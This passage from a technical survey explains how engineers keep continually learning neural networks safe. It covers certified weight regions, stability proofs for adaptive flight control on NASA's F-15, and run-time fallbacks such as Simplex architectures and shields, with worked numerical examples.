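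A network can keep its certified properties and still become much less accurate. In another test, an MNIST network learned two digits at a time. After four rounds of retraining, it still had all 25 of its original robustness certificates, but its overall accuracy had fallen to 34.2 per cent. It recognised 64 per cent of 0s and 78 per cent of 1s, the digits the certificates covered, and more than 95 per cent of 8s and 9s, the newest digits, but none of the digits from 2 to 7. With a fifth of the original training data available, overall accuracy stayed at 89.5 per cent, so engineers should keep old data if they can.

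### Limits on the weights of language models

Researchers can restrict how a language model's weights change, but nobody has certified a region of weights for a whole language model's behaviour. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) base the restriction on rounding. A model released with 4-bit weights stores each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a group of weights. Every value within a certain interval, or cell, rounds to the same code. Liu and colleagues keep each weight inside its cell during training by using tanh, as InterContiNet does.

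The updated model therefore rounds back to exactly the codes that the developer released. In the largest test, a program confirmed this for 24 billion weights. Users can also remove the update by subtracting it. The method taught published models between 83 and 99 per cent of a collection of real facts.

These cells form a box of weights, but the rounding format determines their size, without any proof about the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues say they don't claim that the released model's validation carries over to the updated one. In their experiments, projecting the weights of a failed training run into the box put every weight inside its cell, yet the model was useless at predicting text. The method preserves a version that engineers can return to, so it is a good basis for a fallback.

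*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes another way to restrict the weights, in which a developer proves cryptographically that an update is small, sparse or of low rank without revealing the weights. Checking the proof took 10.5 milliseconds for GPT-2. This method also constrains the parameters rather than the behaviour. A small change in the weights implies a small change in the output only if there is a known limit on how sensitive the output is to the weights, and the resulting bound can be very loose.

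Staying close to a safe model may not preserve its safety either. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives conditions under which fine-tuning must degrade a model's safety training, even if the weights stay close to the original ones. The curvature of the loss can steer later updates towards the directions that matter for safety, even though the first updates seem unrelated to them.

Engineers can estimate some risks for one planned training run. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, studied whether models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters forget particular facts. They did a reference run, nudged the weights at several points, and measured how much the model's preference for each correct answer changed. From this they computed an upper bound on the probability that a similar run, with the training data in a different order, would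 make the model forget a given fact.

The complete bound held in all 112 test conditions, while a simpler version that ignored how the model's responses change during training failed in 14. But the complete bound depends on an assumption about the model that Su and Zhang could not verify. It also covers only runs like the one they measured, whereas a certified weight region covers any training data and any learning method.

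### Depth, width and the remaining room

Certified regions work best for small networks or a single layer, because errors multiply through layers. For example, suppose a chain of layers has one weight per layer, all equal to 1, and its output may rise by at most 20 per cent. If the chain has one layer, its weight may rise by 20 per cent, but if it has ten, each weight may rise by only 1.8 per cent, since 1.018 to the power of ten is about 1.2. These bounds are exact, so a better verifier wouldn't help. In real networks, IBP also loosens the bounds at every layer.

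Width makes the problem worse. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs equal to 1 and each weight may move by 0.001, its output can change by as much as 1. If the weights moved at random within their intervals, the typical change would be only about 0.02. The certificate must cover the worst combination because it has to hold for any learning method.

Errors in early layers pass through every later layer, so the search tends to give early weights very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers of a deep network may end up effectively frozen, which has much the same effect as allowing only the last layer to learn. Wider intervals in one layer also force narrower ones in others. In the motor example, allowing the bias of h1 to rise from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the certified limit on w from 1.13 to 1.06.

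*InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025) works layer by layer instead of carrying intervals through the whole network. It records the range in which most of a layer's inputs fell during earlier tasks, then penalises changes to what the layer computes within that range. This bounds how much each protected layer changes, but it doesn't give a guarantee for the complete network, because changes in earlier components can alter what the layer receives. *InTAct* adds another penalty to discourage this.

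The room for learning can also shrink over time. InterContiNet could still learn after 20 tasks of five classes each, so its boxes don't necessarily collapse quickly. In-cell learning shows a clearer decline. Liu and colleagues estimate that a model with 1.7 billion parameters can absorb a total of only 2.3 to 3.4 times what it absorbs from its first task, unless they round it again to create new cells. When they taught an 8-billion-parameter model six tasks in sequence, they rounded it again after every second task and also rehearsed old material. The model kept at least 92.8 per cent of what it had first learned from each task, but its recall of newly taught material fell from 0.76 on the first task to 0.38 on the last in one run, and from 0.82 to 0.45 in the other.

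A region that is too small may reject safe updates. If the motor needs w = 1.5, the two-case region stops updates at 1.13, although the specification holds up to 2.13. Engineers can take the network with w = 1.5 out of the learning loop, verify it with three cases and certify a new region up to 1.63. If they had written the old region into an FDA change control plan, they might have to apply for a new plan. If the new task needs w = 2.2, no certified region can include it, because the network exceeds the limit at that weight.

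## Proving that the learning rule stays stable

NASA's F-15 research aircraft updated its neural network 80 times a second, which left 12.5 milliseconds to verify each new set of weights. Even the fastest check in Wei and Liu's experiments took almost ten times as long. A certified weight region would have helped little, because the network had to adapt to damage and nobody could predict how far its weights would need to move.

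In such cases the proof has to be about the learning rule, the formula that turns each error into a change in the weights. Control engineers call this rule an adaptive law. If they can prove that it keeps both the error and the weights within bounds, the proof covers every network the rule produces.

### One function for the error and the weights

Suppose a steady wind pushes a machine off course. Its error e changes at a rate of d + u, where d is the unknown push and u is the controller's command. The controller estimates the push with a single weight w and sets u = −ke − w. If k is 2, d is 0.8 and w stays at zero, the error settles at 0.4.

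For a fixed controller, a Lyapunov function depends only on the machine's state. Here it must also measure how far the weight is from its ideal value w*, which in this example is d:

V = e²/2 + (w − w*)²/(2γ),

where γ is the learning rate. The rate of change of V is

−ke² − e(w − w*) + (w − w*)·(rate of change of w)/γ.

The second term could make V rise, but engineers can choose how w changes. If they choose a rate of γe, the last two terms cancel, and V changes at a rate of −ke², which is never positive.

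If γ is 1 and both e and w start at zero, V starts at 0.32. Since V can't rise, the error never exceeds 0.8 and w stays between 0 and 1.6. We can establish these bounds without checking any individual weight. The error bound is loose, because the error peaks at 0.29 and then returns to zero.

Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, give the version for a network. Its output is W·μ(x), where μ(x) contains the outputs of the hidden neurons and only the last-layer weights W learn. The unknown part of the machine's behaviour equals W*·μ(x) + ε, where ε is the error that remains even with ideal weights. Each weight changes at a rate of γ·μ(x)·e, so it moves fastest when the error is large and its own neuron is active. The same cancellation leaves

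rate of change of V = −ke² + eε,

which is negative whenever the error is larger than |ε|/k.

### Weight drift and damping

When the error is smaller than that, V can rise and the weights can drift. For example, suppose the target is x = 0, so the error is x, and one weight multiplies x. That weight changes at a rate of γx², which is never negative. If the machine rests at its target but the sensor flickers between −0.1 and 0.1, a learning rate of γ = 10 raises the weight by 0.1 every second, or 6 every minute. The controller reacts more and more strongly to tiny errors, and eventually the machine may start to shake.

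A damping term prevents this by pulling every weight towards zero:

rate of change of w = γ(μe − σw), with a small positive σ.

The rate of change of V is then at most

−(k/2)e² − (σ/2)(w − w*)² + ε²/(2k) + (σ/2)w*².

The two negative terms grow with the error and with the weight's distance from its ideal value. If ε is bounded, so are the two positive terms. V therefore falls whenever it is large, so the error and the weights stay bounded. With σ = 0.1, the sensor noise could raise the drifting weight only to 0.1.

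Damping also pulls correct weights towards zero. In the wind example, with the same σ, w settles at 0.67 instead of 0.8, leaving a permanent error of 0.07. Some laws, including the one on the F-15, multiply the damping by the size of the error, so the damping fades as the error shrinks. Engineers can also stop learning while the error is below a threshold (a dead zone) or put hard limits on the weights.

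### What the proof assumes

The argument depends on several assumptions about the machine and the computer:

- **Ideal weights exist.** With some fixed weights, the network must match the unknown behaviour to within a fixed error, for every state the machine reaches.
- **The ideal weights change slowly.** A sudden failure moves them, so V jumps and the bounds widen.
- **The controller can measure the state.** The basic proof allows for no missing, delayed or noisy measurements.
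- **The effect of a command is known, at least roughly.** Emami and colleagues allow some error in the estimated strength of the controls, but the sign must be right and the estimate must be more than half the true value.
- **The machine carries out the command.** The basic proof ignores the limits and delays of real actuators.
- **The weights change continuously.** With 80 updates a second, the error in the wind example grows without limit if γ exceeds 160, although the continuous proof allows any positive γ.

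The proof doesn't show that the weights approach their ideal values. That requires persistent excitation, which means inputs that vary enough to reveal each weight's effect. For example, if an aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the data are the same whether a push is constant or depends on speed. Engineers therefore often disturb the machine deliberately when learning starts.

Good tracking can also hide poor learning. In a satellite simulation by Emami and colleagues, adapting the hidden neurons as well as the last layer cut the average tracking error by about 40 per cent, but their tables show that the average error in the network's estimate rose from 0.0026 to 0.0039.

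### NASA's F-15 programme

Engineers began working on adaptive autopilots in the early 1950s. Research declined after the crash of the X-15 rocket plane, according to *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009). NASA and Boeing returned to the idea with the Intelligent Flight Control System, which ran from 1999 to 2009. They used a heavily modified F-15 with canards, small extra wings in front of the main ones.

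In the first generation, a network trained before flight estimated how the aircraft responds to its control surfaces and to changes in its motion. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, by Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, describes a second network that learned in flight how these estimates differed from estimates calculated from current sensor data. The first network flew in 1999 and the second in 2003, but Emami and colleagues report that the flight controls never made full use of what the second network had learned.

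The second generation, which flew from 2006 to 2008, didn't estimate the aircraft's properties. It corrected the controls directly:

1. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movements into the response of an ideal aircraft.
2. A simplified model of the F-15 calculated the control-surface positions needed for that response.
3. A conventional feedback controller corrected the remaining error.
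4. A neural network learned from the same error and added its own correction.

Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues describe the design in *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft*. Roll, pitch and yaw each had a separate network, with six, seven and ten inputs. The weights followed the law

rate of change of W = −G(U·B + L·|U|·W),

where U is the error signal, B contains the processed inputs, G is the learning rate and L sets the damping. The minus sign appears because they subtract the aircraft's motion from the reference rather than the other way round.

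### The simulated failures and flight results

The engineers simulated two kinds of damage in flight. They locked one stabilator, a movable half of the horizontal tail, at a fixed angle. They also applied a multiplier to the canards' response to the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A multiplier of 1 was normal, and negative values made the aircraft less stable.

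In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured two safety margins after the canard failure. The gain margin in the table, converted from decibels, is the percentage by which the controller's response could weaken before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the aircraft could tolerate, expressed as an angle.

| Canard multiplier | Gain margin without learning | With learning | Phase margin without learning | With learning |
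|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | – | 12° | – |

Learning helped most after the more severe failures. It also brought the aircraft's response closer to the reference model, though a pilot could still notice the difference.

However, the weights didn't settle. Dead zones turned learning off when errors were below 120 per cent of those seen in normal manoeuvres, but larger errors kept changing the weights. In two runs at a multiplier of −1.5, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency. During the second, one weight hit its lower limit of −0.5. The controller's response kept getting stronger, which reduced the margin at high frequencies and could eventually have made the airframe vibrate.

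Emami and colleagues report that, with the stabilator locked, pitch control was slightly better in some cases, but the interaction between pilot and controller occasionally caused roll oscillations. Later changes to the inputs, damping and dead zones improved performance considerably. The aircraft was retired in January 2009.

### Limiting what the network could do

The learning software ran on a single separate processor, while the conventional controls ran on four redundant computers. The engineers assumed that the single processor could at any time command a control surface to move as far and as fast as possible. If it did, the pilot wanted the aircraft's acceleration to change by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways. The structural load also had to stay below 80 per cent of the design limit.

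The first safeguard switched the network off when the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, angles and accelerations. Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that this wasn't enough. In one simulation, the safeguard reacted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

They therefore added a "floating limiter", which placed a moving window around each of the network's commands. Inside the window the command could change at full speed, but the window moved slowly. A command that kept pushing in one direction reached the edge, where the limiter slowed it and stopped the network from learning. If this lasted more than a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controls took over. In the same simulation, the peak fell to about 2.3 g.

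The team tested the limiter by inserting a false command at a different half-second point in each run of a simulated manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. Burken and Larson also describe a monitor that estimated loads at 40 places on the airframe. The floating limiter switched the network off 14 times. These interventions made the flights safer but cut short some of the learning the programme was meant to test.

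### Why the stability proof was "not conclusive"

Larson and colleagues write that a Lyapunov proof guarantees bounds on the tracking error and the network's weights. But Burken and Larson, who both worked on that paper, say in their slides that the project's attempt to use Lyapunov methods for verification "was not conclusive". Both statements can be true, because the guarantee comes from a theorem with assumptions, while the slides are about a particular aircraft.

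Burken and Larson don't explain what went wrong, but several difficulties seem likely from the design. The theorem assumes that some ideal weights would keep the remaining error small, and nobody could list every kind of damage and show that such weights exist for each. The real aircraft also had a pilot who reacted to its movements, actuators with limits, and a frame that could bend. A proof about the adaptive law alone wouldn't cover the floating limiter, which could interrupt learning, or a faulty processor that didn't run the law at all.

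Even a valid bound could have been too large to be useful. For example, a bounded acceleration could still reach 10.5 g, which is over the pilot's limit. In the wind example, the proof allows an error of 0.8, while the machine's error never exceeds 0.4 without any learning. To calculate the bound, engineers also need to know how far the weights start from their ideal values, which they can't know for damage that hasn't happened yet.

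The project therefore based its safety case on limiting the single processor's commands. That let it run test flights without settling the stability question, but only because the conventional controls could still fly the aircraft. If damage were so severe that only the network could compensate for it, switching the network off would not be safe.

### Monitoring the learning itself

Researchers connected with the programme also looked for ways to judge the network while it learned. Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004) argued in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems* that traditional testing and proof methods can't certify these systems because the assumptions behind those methods don't hold. They proposed a general framework for reasoning about online learning and reported preliminary results for particular networks.

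Liu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that framework, built two monitors for the first-generation online network. One checked for unfamiliar data. It transformed 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal simulated flight, found the smallest sphere that enclosed them, with some tolerance, and classed later points outside the sphere as novel. The novelty score rose sharply after a simulated stabilator jam, and even more after the loss of half an aileron, a control surface on the wing.

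The controller can't choose the right response from novelty alone. A failure produces novel data when the network most needs to learn, so a filter that blocked all such data would prevent the adaptation engineers wanted.

The second monitor used four "Lyapunov-like" functions to measure how well the network represented its current data. Their values spiked when the stabilator jammed and returned almost to zero within about 50 readings, or 2.5 seconds. Recovery took longer after the aileron damage. Learning settled in these two short simulations, but unlike a Lyapunov proof, the results don't show that it must settle after other failures.

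For the second generation, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the network's output with a tool that treated the weights as a probability distribution and calculated a confidence interval around the output. In a simulated canard failure, the interval was narrow at first, widened sharply at the failure, and narrowed again as the network adapted. A narrow interval is evidence that learning has settled, but the network could still have settled on a harmful correction.

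### Online reinforcement learning on a passenger jet

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes the first flights of an online reinforcement-learning controller on an aircraft certified under Europe's rules for large aeroplanes, a Cessna Citation II. The controller started without a model of the aircraft. It fitted a simple local model to sensor readings 1,000 times a second, estimated its future tracking error, and chose control movements that reduced this error.

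The researchers verified the controller mainly by simulation. A search program varied properties such as the aircraft's balance and control strength to find the combination that produced the worst tracking. The researchers then retuned the learning settings for that combination. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can't rule out a worse case that the search missed. Konatala and colleagues cite the limited theory of stability margins for adaptive control as a reason to use simulations.

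They flew 36 trials, controlling either pitch or roll:

| Flights | Trials | Met the specification |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 |
| August 2023 | 13 | 12 |
| December 2023 | 15 | 13 |

In two of the failed trials, the model had learned parameters with the wrong sign, and in at least one of these the controller's commands were also inverted. The sign assumption in the Lyapunov proof excludes this kind of error. Both failures in December happened when the crew extended the flaps to 40 degrees while the controller was learning. Konatala and colleagues also counted some trials with oscillations as successful because they met the specification.

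The team tested only 11 of its 15 design requirements, leaving out resistance to turbulence, quality of response, tolerance of engine failure and handling qualities. The flights therefore show that the controller can learn to track commands and adapt to several flap and landing-gear positions, but not yet that it can save a damaged aircraft. Konatala and colleagues add that the US aviation regulator had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in national airspace.

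In *Flying Qualities Assessment for Nonlinear Adaptive Control Validation*, Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez (2025) combine adaptive control with a fixed baseline controller for the Cessna Citation X. They judge the result by its flying qualities, which a bound on the tracking error doesn't measure.

### Stability proofs for deeper networks

Recent proofs cover more complicated networks than the F-15's weighted sums. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) adapts one selected layer of a deep network after a fault and proves that the tracking error stays bounded. The proof still assumes that fixed ideal weights exist. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random changes to the weights to make the network explore more, so its bounds on the tracking and weight errors are probabilistic.

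*Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2025) uses changes in a candidate Lyapunov function to guide the training of an online flight controller, and tests the controller in simulation. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) adds a network to a stable feedback controller and trains the network entirely in simulation, so it doesn't need to learn in flight.

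*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (Patil, 2026) proves bounds for networks that learn a machine's dynamics by predicting whole stretches of its motion. This is harder than learning from the current error, because changing the weights affects every later point of the prediction. Patil shows that the training gradient still consists of a term that corrects the weight error and a disturbance whose known bound shrinks as the stretches get shorter. Damping and a limit on the size of the weights then keep the weight error bounded.

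With noisy velocity measurements, Patil's main method had the lowest median prediction error on three of four simulated control tasks, while a competing method's error grew by up to eight times. The proof guarantees that the learning won't diverge, but it assumes that the machine's motion stays bounded. In the experiments, a separate stabilising controller has to keep the motion bounded, so the machine's safety depends on that controller.

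## Checking each output while the system learns

Patil's experiments and NASA's F-15 flights both depended on a conventional controller to keep the machine safe while a network learned. Engineers can base the whole safety argument on this idea by leaving the learner unverified and proving the safety of a small program that checks each output before it takes effect. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it still holds whenever and however they change.

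### A learned controller and a trusted fallback

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s to make it safe to upgrade control software while it runs. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to neural networks. A learned controller proposes commands, and a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe serves as the fallback. A decision rule chooses which of the two controls the machine.

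The fallback can keep the machine safe only if it takes over in certain states. Brakes don't help a rover that is moving fast toward a wall a centimetre away. Engineers therefore work out the recoverable region R, the set of all states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely. R contains no unsafe states, and the fallback keeps the machine inside R. If f(s, a) is the state that follows s under the command a, and β(s) is the fallback's command in s, then f(s, β(s)) is in R whenever s is.

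The decision rule accepts a learned command a only if f(s, a) also lies in R. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, while recovery is still possible. A machine that starts in R then stays there, because both accepted and fallback commands lead to states in R.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do the learner's job. For example, a fallback can keep a rover from hitting anything by stopping it, even though the rover then won't reach its destination.

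### A braking rule with numbers

Phan and colleagues simulated a rover that drives to a target among obstacles. Its fallback first brakes as hard as possible. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which is at most 0.2 m for this rover because its top speed is 0.8 m/s and its deceleration is 1.6 m/s². The rover must also stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, and another 0.01 m allows for parts of an obstacle that stick out between the lines of sight of its 32 distance sensors. At top speed, a state is therefore recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away.

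The rover gets a new command every 0.1 seconds and covers 0.08 m in that time at top speed. The decision rule simulates each proposed command for one step and checks the result. Suppose the rover is heading straight for an obstacle and the learned controller keeps proposing top speed:

| Distance now | Distance after one more step | Distance required | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 m | 0.50 m | 0.41 m | Accept |
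| 0.50 m | 0.42 m | 0.41 m | Accept |
| 0.42 m | 0.34 m | 0.41 m | Brake now |

The rover stops 0.22 m from the obstacle. A rule based only on the current distance would have accepted the third command, because 0.42 is more than 0.41. The rover would have started braking one step later and stopped at 0.14 m, inside the safety margin.

The calculation has to include any further delay. If the brakes took another 0.1 seconds to respond, the rule would have to switch 0.08 m earlier. A higher speed makes a larger difference. At 1.6 m/s, the braking distance would be 0.8 m, four times as long.

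The original Simplex design never gave control back automatically. Phan and colleagues' version returns it once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which is the required 0.41 m plus the distance covered in five steps at top speed. Without this extra distance, control might switch between the two controllers at almost every step.

### Deciding when to switch in a more complex system

For most machines, no formula as simple as the braking distance describes the recoverable region. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the switching rule from a barrier function h that proves the fallback safe. In the paper's convention, h is negative in unsafe states. The rule estimates h one step ahead from its current value and rates of change, then subtracts the largest possible error of the estimate. The fallback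 takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the next step might leave the range for which the error bound holds. Evaluating this formula takes much less computation than finding every state the system could reach.

The learned controller regulated the voltage of a solar installation in a simulated local power grid. The voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of its target. With only the solar installation connected, the learned controller took an average of 67.5 milliseconds to bring the voltage close to the target, compared with 102.3 milliseconds for the fallback controller.

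To test whether the rule switched too early, Damare and colleagues replaced the learned controller with one that kept raising the voltage. The rule switched after 127.4 steps on average, and the voltage would have broken the limit after 130.2. They also attacked the learned controller from 100,000 starting states in each of three grid set-ups and found 8, 6 and 5 that led to a violation, but none did with the fallback in place. However, the proof assumes an exact model without noise, and they leave noise to future work.

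A fallback that works well may itself be hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback with checks at run time. The paper proves that this architecture prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural controllers occasionally give unsafe commands.

### Retraining the learner after a switch

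Phan and colleagues train the learned controller on the situations that trigger a switch, because these are the ones it handles badly. While the fallback drives, the learned controller keeps proposing commands, and a simulator works out where each would have led. A command that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region receives a penalty of 20,000 points, and reaching the target brings a reward of 10,000.

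They ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs and drove for 70,974 steps, with one update to the network at each step. None of these updates affected the safety proof. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback on 1,000 starting points, ending a run as soon as the decision rule would have switched:

| Updates | Switch needed | Reached target | Ran out of time |
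|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates, which came from runs where the network had made a mistake, helped more than three million additional steps of ordinary training. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, and the retrained network still needed the fallback in 8 runs.

The choice of which commands to train on also matters. In a separate test with a pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained the network only on the replacement. The trained network still proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, because it had not learned from the consequences of its own bad commands. When they instead trained it on those commands with a penalty, it proposed none. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training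 and Performance* (2022) likewise warns that learners can become dependent on the safety check.

Training on the fallback's commands can still work. Damare and colleagues found that it helped about as much as training on simulated results of the learner's own commands, though they also penalised the command that had caused the switch. The length of the retraining mattered more. The retrained network was still vulnerable to some of the attacks when control returned to the learner soonest, but withstood all of them when the fallback kept control for longer, which extended the retraining.

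Cao, Mao and colleagues tried a similar method on a real four-legged robot in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024). They call the learner the student and the fallback the teacher. A quadratic function of the robot's state measures how close the robot is to the edge of the safe region, and equals 1 at the edge. When the value reached 0.65, the teacher took over for ten steps and steered the robot back towards the middle. The software also replaced the student's commands in the training data with the teacher's.

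Without the teacher, the robot broke its safety limits, both when it used the controller trained in simulation and when it continued learning. It stayed within them in every run that Cao and colleagues show when the teacher was on. They report that after 20 runs of 15 seconds each, the student had learned to walk safely with the teacher switched off. Their evidence for this is a video of one robot. A later design, *Real-DRL* (2025), returns control to the student only once the teacher has brought the robot back to a safe state, and trains the student on both its own experience and the teacher's.

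The teacher's guarantee assumes that the robot differs from its model by no more than a certain amount. It also depends on a solver recomputing the teacher's control law while the robot moves, and this usually takes 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. Cao and colleagues chose a solver suited to real-time use, although they had found another to be more reliable.

### Shields

If a system has a limited number of states and actions, engineers can calculate in advance which actions are safe in each state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call the resulting filter a shield. They write the safety rule in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". They combine this rule with a rough model of the environment and treat the problem as a game, which the system wins if it never breaks the rule. The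 shield permits an action only if the system can still win afterwards, whatever moves the model allows the environment to make.

One example is a water tank that must neither reach 100 litres nor run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, consumers draw 0 to 1 litre per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield prevents the learner from opening it above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. When the level is between these limits, the learner can choose freely, for example to save energy.

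Engineers can place the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe ones. The second arrangement also works for a controller that has already finished training. In both cases, the shield needs no information about the learner's weights.

In a driving simulation, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank task, both learners found the best strategy, but the shielded one needed much less time. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations of two rules about when a submarine must surface, without changing the score. A shield that replaces actions must stay in place after training because the learner may still choose unsafe actions.

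Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for a model as the main disadvantage of shielding. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world, which it can do because the grid world is itself a program. For a physical machine, engineers still have to establish that the model covers everything the machine might do.

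### When the physical model may be wrong

The braking rule is safe only if the rover really slows at 1.6 m/s². On a slippery floor that halves its deceleration, it would need 0.4 m to stop. If it started braking 0.42 m from the obstacle, it would stop 0.02 m short of it.

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) prepare several models in advance. Each model consists of equations for the physical system, a control program, a safety property and a computer-checked proof that the program ensures the property. A "verification-preserving model update" changes the equations, the program and the proof together. For example, one update makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, requires the controller to stay clear of the whole circle, and adds the missing steps to the proof. Other updates add noise to the equations or insert a measured value for the braking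 force.

Engineers make most of these updates before deployment, because finding the new proofs takes time. While the system runs, the software permits only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and it discards a model as soon as an observation contradicts it. With one model for a dry floor and one for a slippery floor, the rover would at first need 0.61 m at top speed. If the rover decelerated at 1.6 m/s² in a braking test, the software would drop the slippery model and the required distance would fall to 0.41 m. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that favours safe actions likely to rule out a model.

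Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control whose accelerations were multiplied by an unknown factor, which could change between episodes but not within one. Over 1,000 training episodes, their method had no crashes, while an earlier method had 204 and earned less reward. In a second test, a car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian who might step onto a crosswalk. The software restored the full set of models between the two tasks, because a model that was wrong for the first might be right for the second. For both tests, they translated the run-time checks into Python by hand, so the proofs didn't cover the code that ran.

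The safety theorem requires one of the initial models to be accurate. If the rover can slow at only 0.4 m/s², both models are wrong, and the first hard braking may reveal this too late. Once the published algorithm has discarded every model, any action meets the condition "safe under all remaining models" because none remain, so engineers need a separate rule that stops the machine.

### A floor under every probability

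A classifier can fall back on an earlier answer. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) applies this idea to graph neural networks, which classify items using information from linked items. The original network's weights never change, but a learned component proposes changes to the intermediate values the network computes as it processes an input.

The changed prediction may be used only if every class c keeps a minimum share of its former probability:

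p_new(c) ≥ e^(−H) · p_old(c).

With H = 0.1, the factor is about 0.905, so a probability of 0.90 can't fall below 0.81. The checker doesn't need the correct label. It traces each internal change through the remaining frozen layers and bounds the largest effect on the output, much as a verifier does. If the bounds don't prove that the floor holds, the checker computes tighter ones. If these fail too, the system returns the old predictions for the whole batch.

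Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez used a looser floor in their experiments. They set H = 1, so a class had to keep only 37 per cent of its probability. They also capped the average allowance used in each batch of 4,096 items at 0.05, so at most one item in twenty could use the full allowance. The next table shows the results for 2,048 batches from a network of research papers. The gain is the average reduction in cross-entropy. A regression is a batch whose loss rises by more than 0.002, and the bound on how often regressions occur holds with 95 per cent confidence. Latency is relative to running the old network once.

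| Method | Gain | Bound on regressions | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned change without the floor | 0.0039 | 8.81% | 2.18 |
| Correction of the final output, with the floor | 0.0056 | 1.07% | 1.25 |
| Reference-Tail Trust | 0.0065 | 0.95% | 1.42 |
| Reference-Tail Trust, batch limit 0.002 | 0.0020 | 0 | 1.42 |

The system returned the old predictions for only 7 of the 2,048 batches. The floor made the learned change safer and more useful, but the gain is small. A reduction of 0.0065 multiplies the probability of the correct class by about 1.0065 on average. The simpler method, which corrects only the final output and gives the same floor, achieves most of this gain.

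If engineers have a complete retrained network, they could run the old and new networks one after the other and take a weighted average of their outputs. Running both takes 2.00 times the original latency, compared with 2.24 times for checking the new network's internal changes. With H = 0.1, a mixture of 90.5 per cent old and 9.5 per cent new probabilities always meets the floor.

### What the fallback costs

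Some machines have a weaker fallback than braking. In another of Phan and colleagues' tests, a network controls an insulin pump for people with diabetes. The pump can't remove insulin from the body, so the strongest safety measure is to switch it off. The decision rule has to do this before the insulin already delivered is enough to bring the patient's blood sugar down to 4 mmol/L. A deliberately undertrained network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining, and in none after 61 updates. The fallback protects only against low blood sugar, and switching off the pump makes high blood sugar worse.

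A cautious rule can also keep the learned controller from being used much. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, the rover's side sensors read at most 0.65 m when it drives down the middle. The learned controller may drive at top speed there, but after a single bad command the fallback keeps control to the end of the corridor, because the rover can't reach the return distance of 0.81 m from both walls. Allowing for two steps instead of five would solve this problem by lowering the return distance to 0.57 m, but it would risk more frequent switching.

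*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a controller that normally learns both what to do and how long to wait before the next command. When the researchers fixed the waiting time in a pendulum test, the safety check intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps, and the system behaved like the standard controller it was meant to improve on. When the controller learned both, removing the check made the results worse. Engineers should therefore record how often the check intervenes, because a system can have a perfect safety record while its learned part contributes almost nothing.

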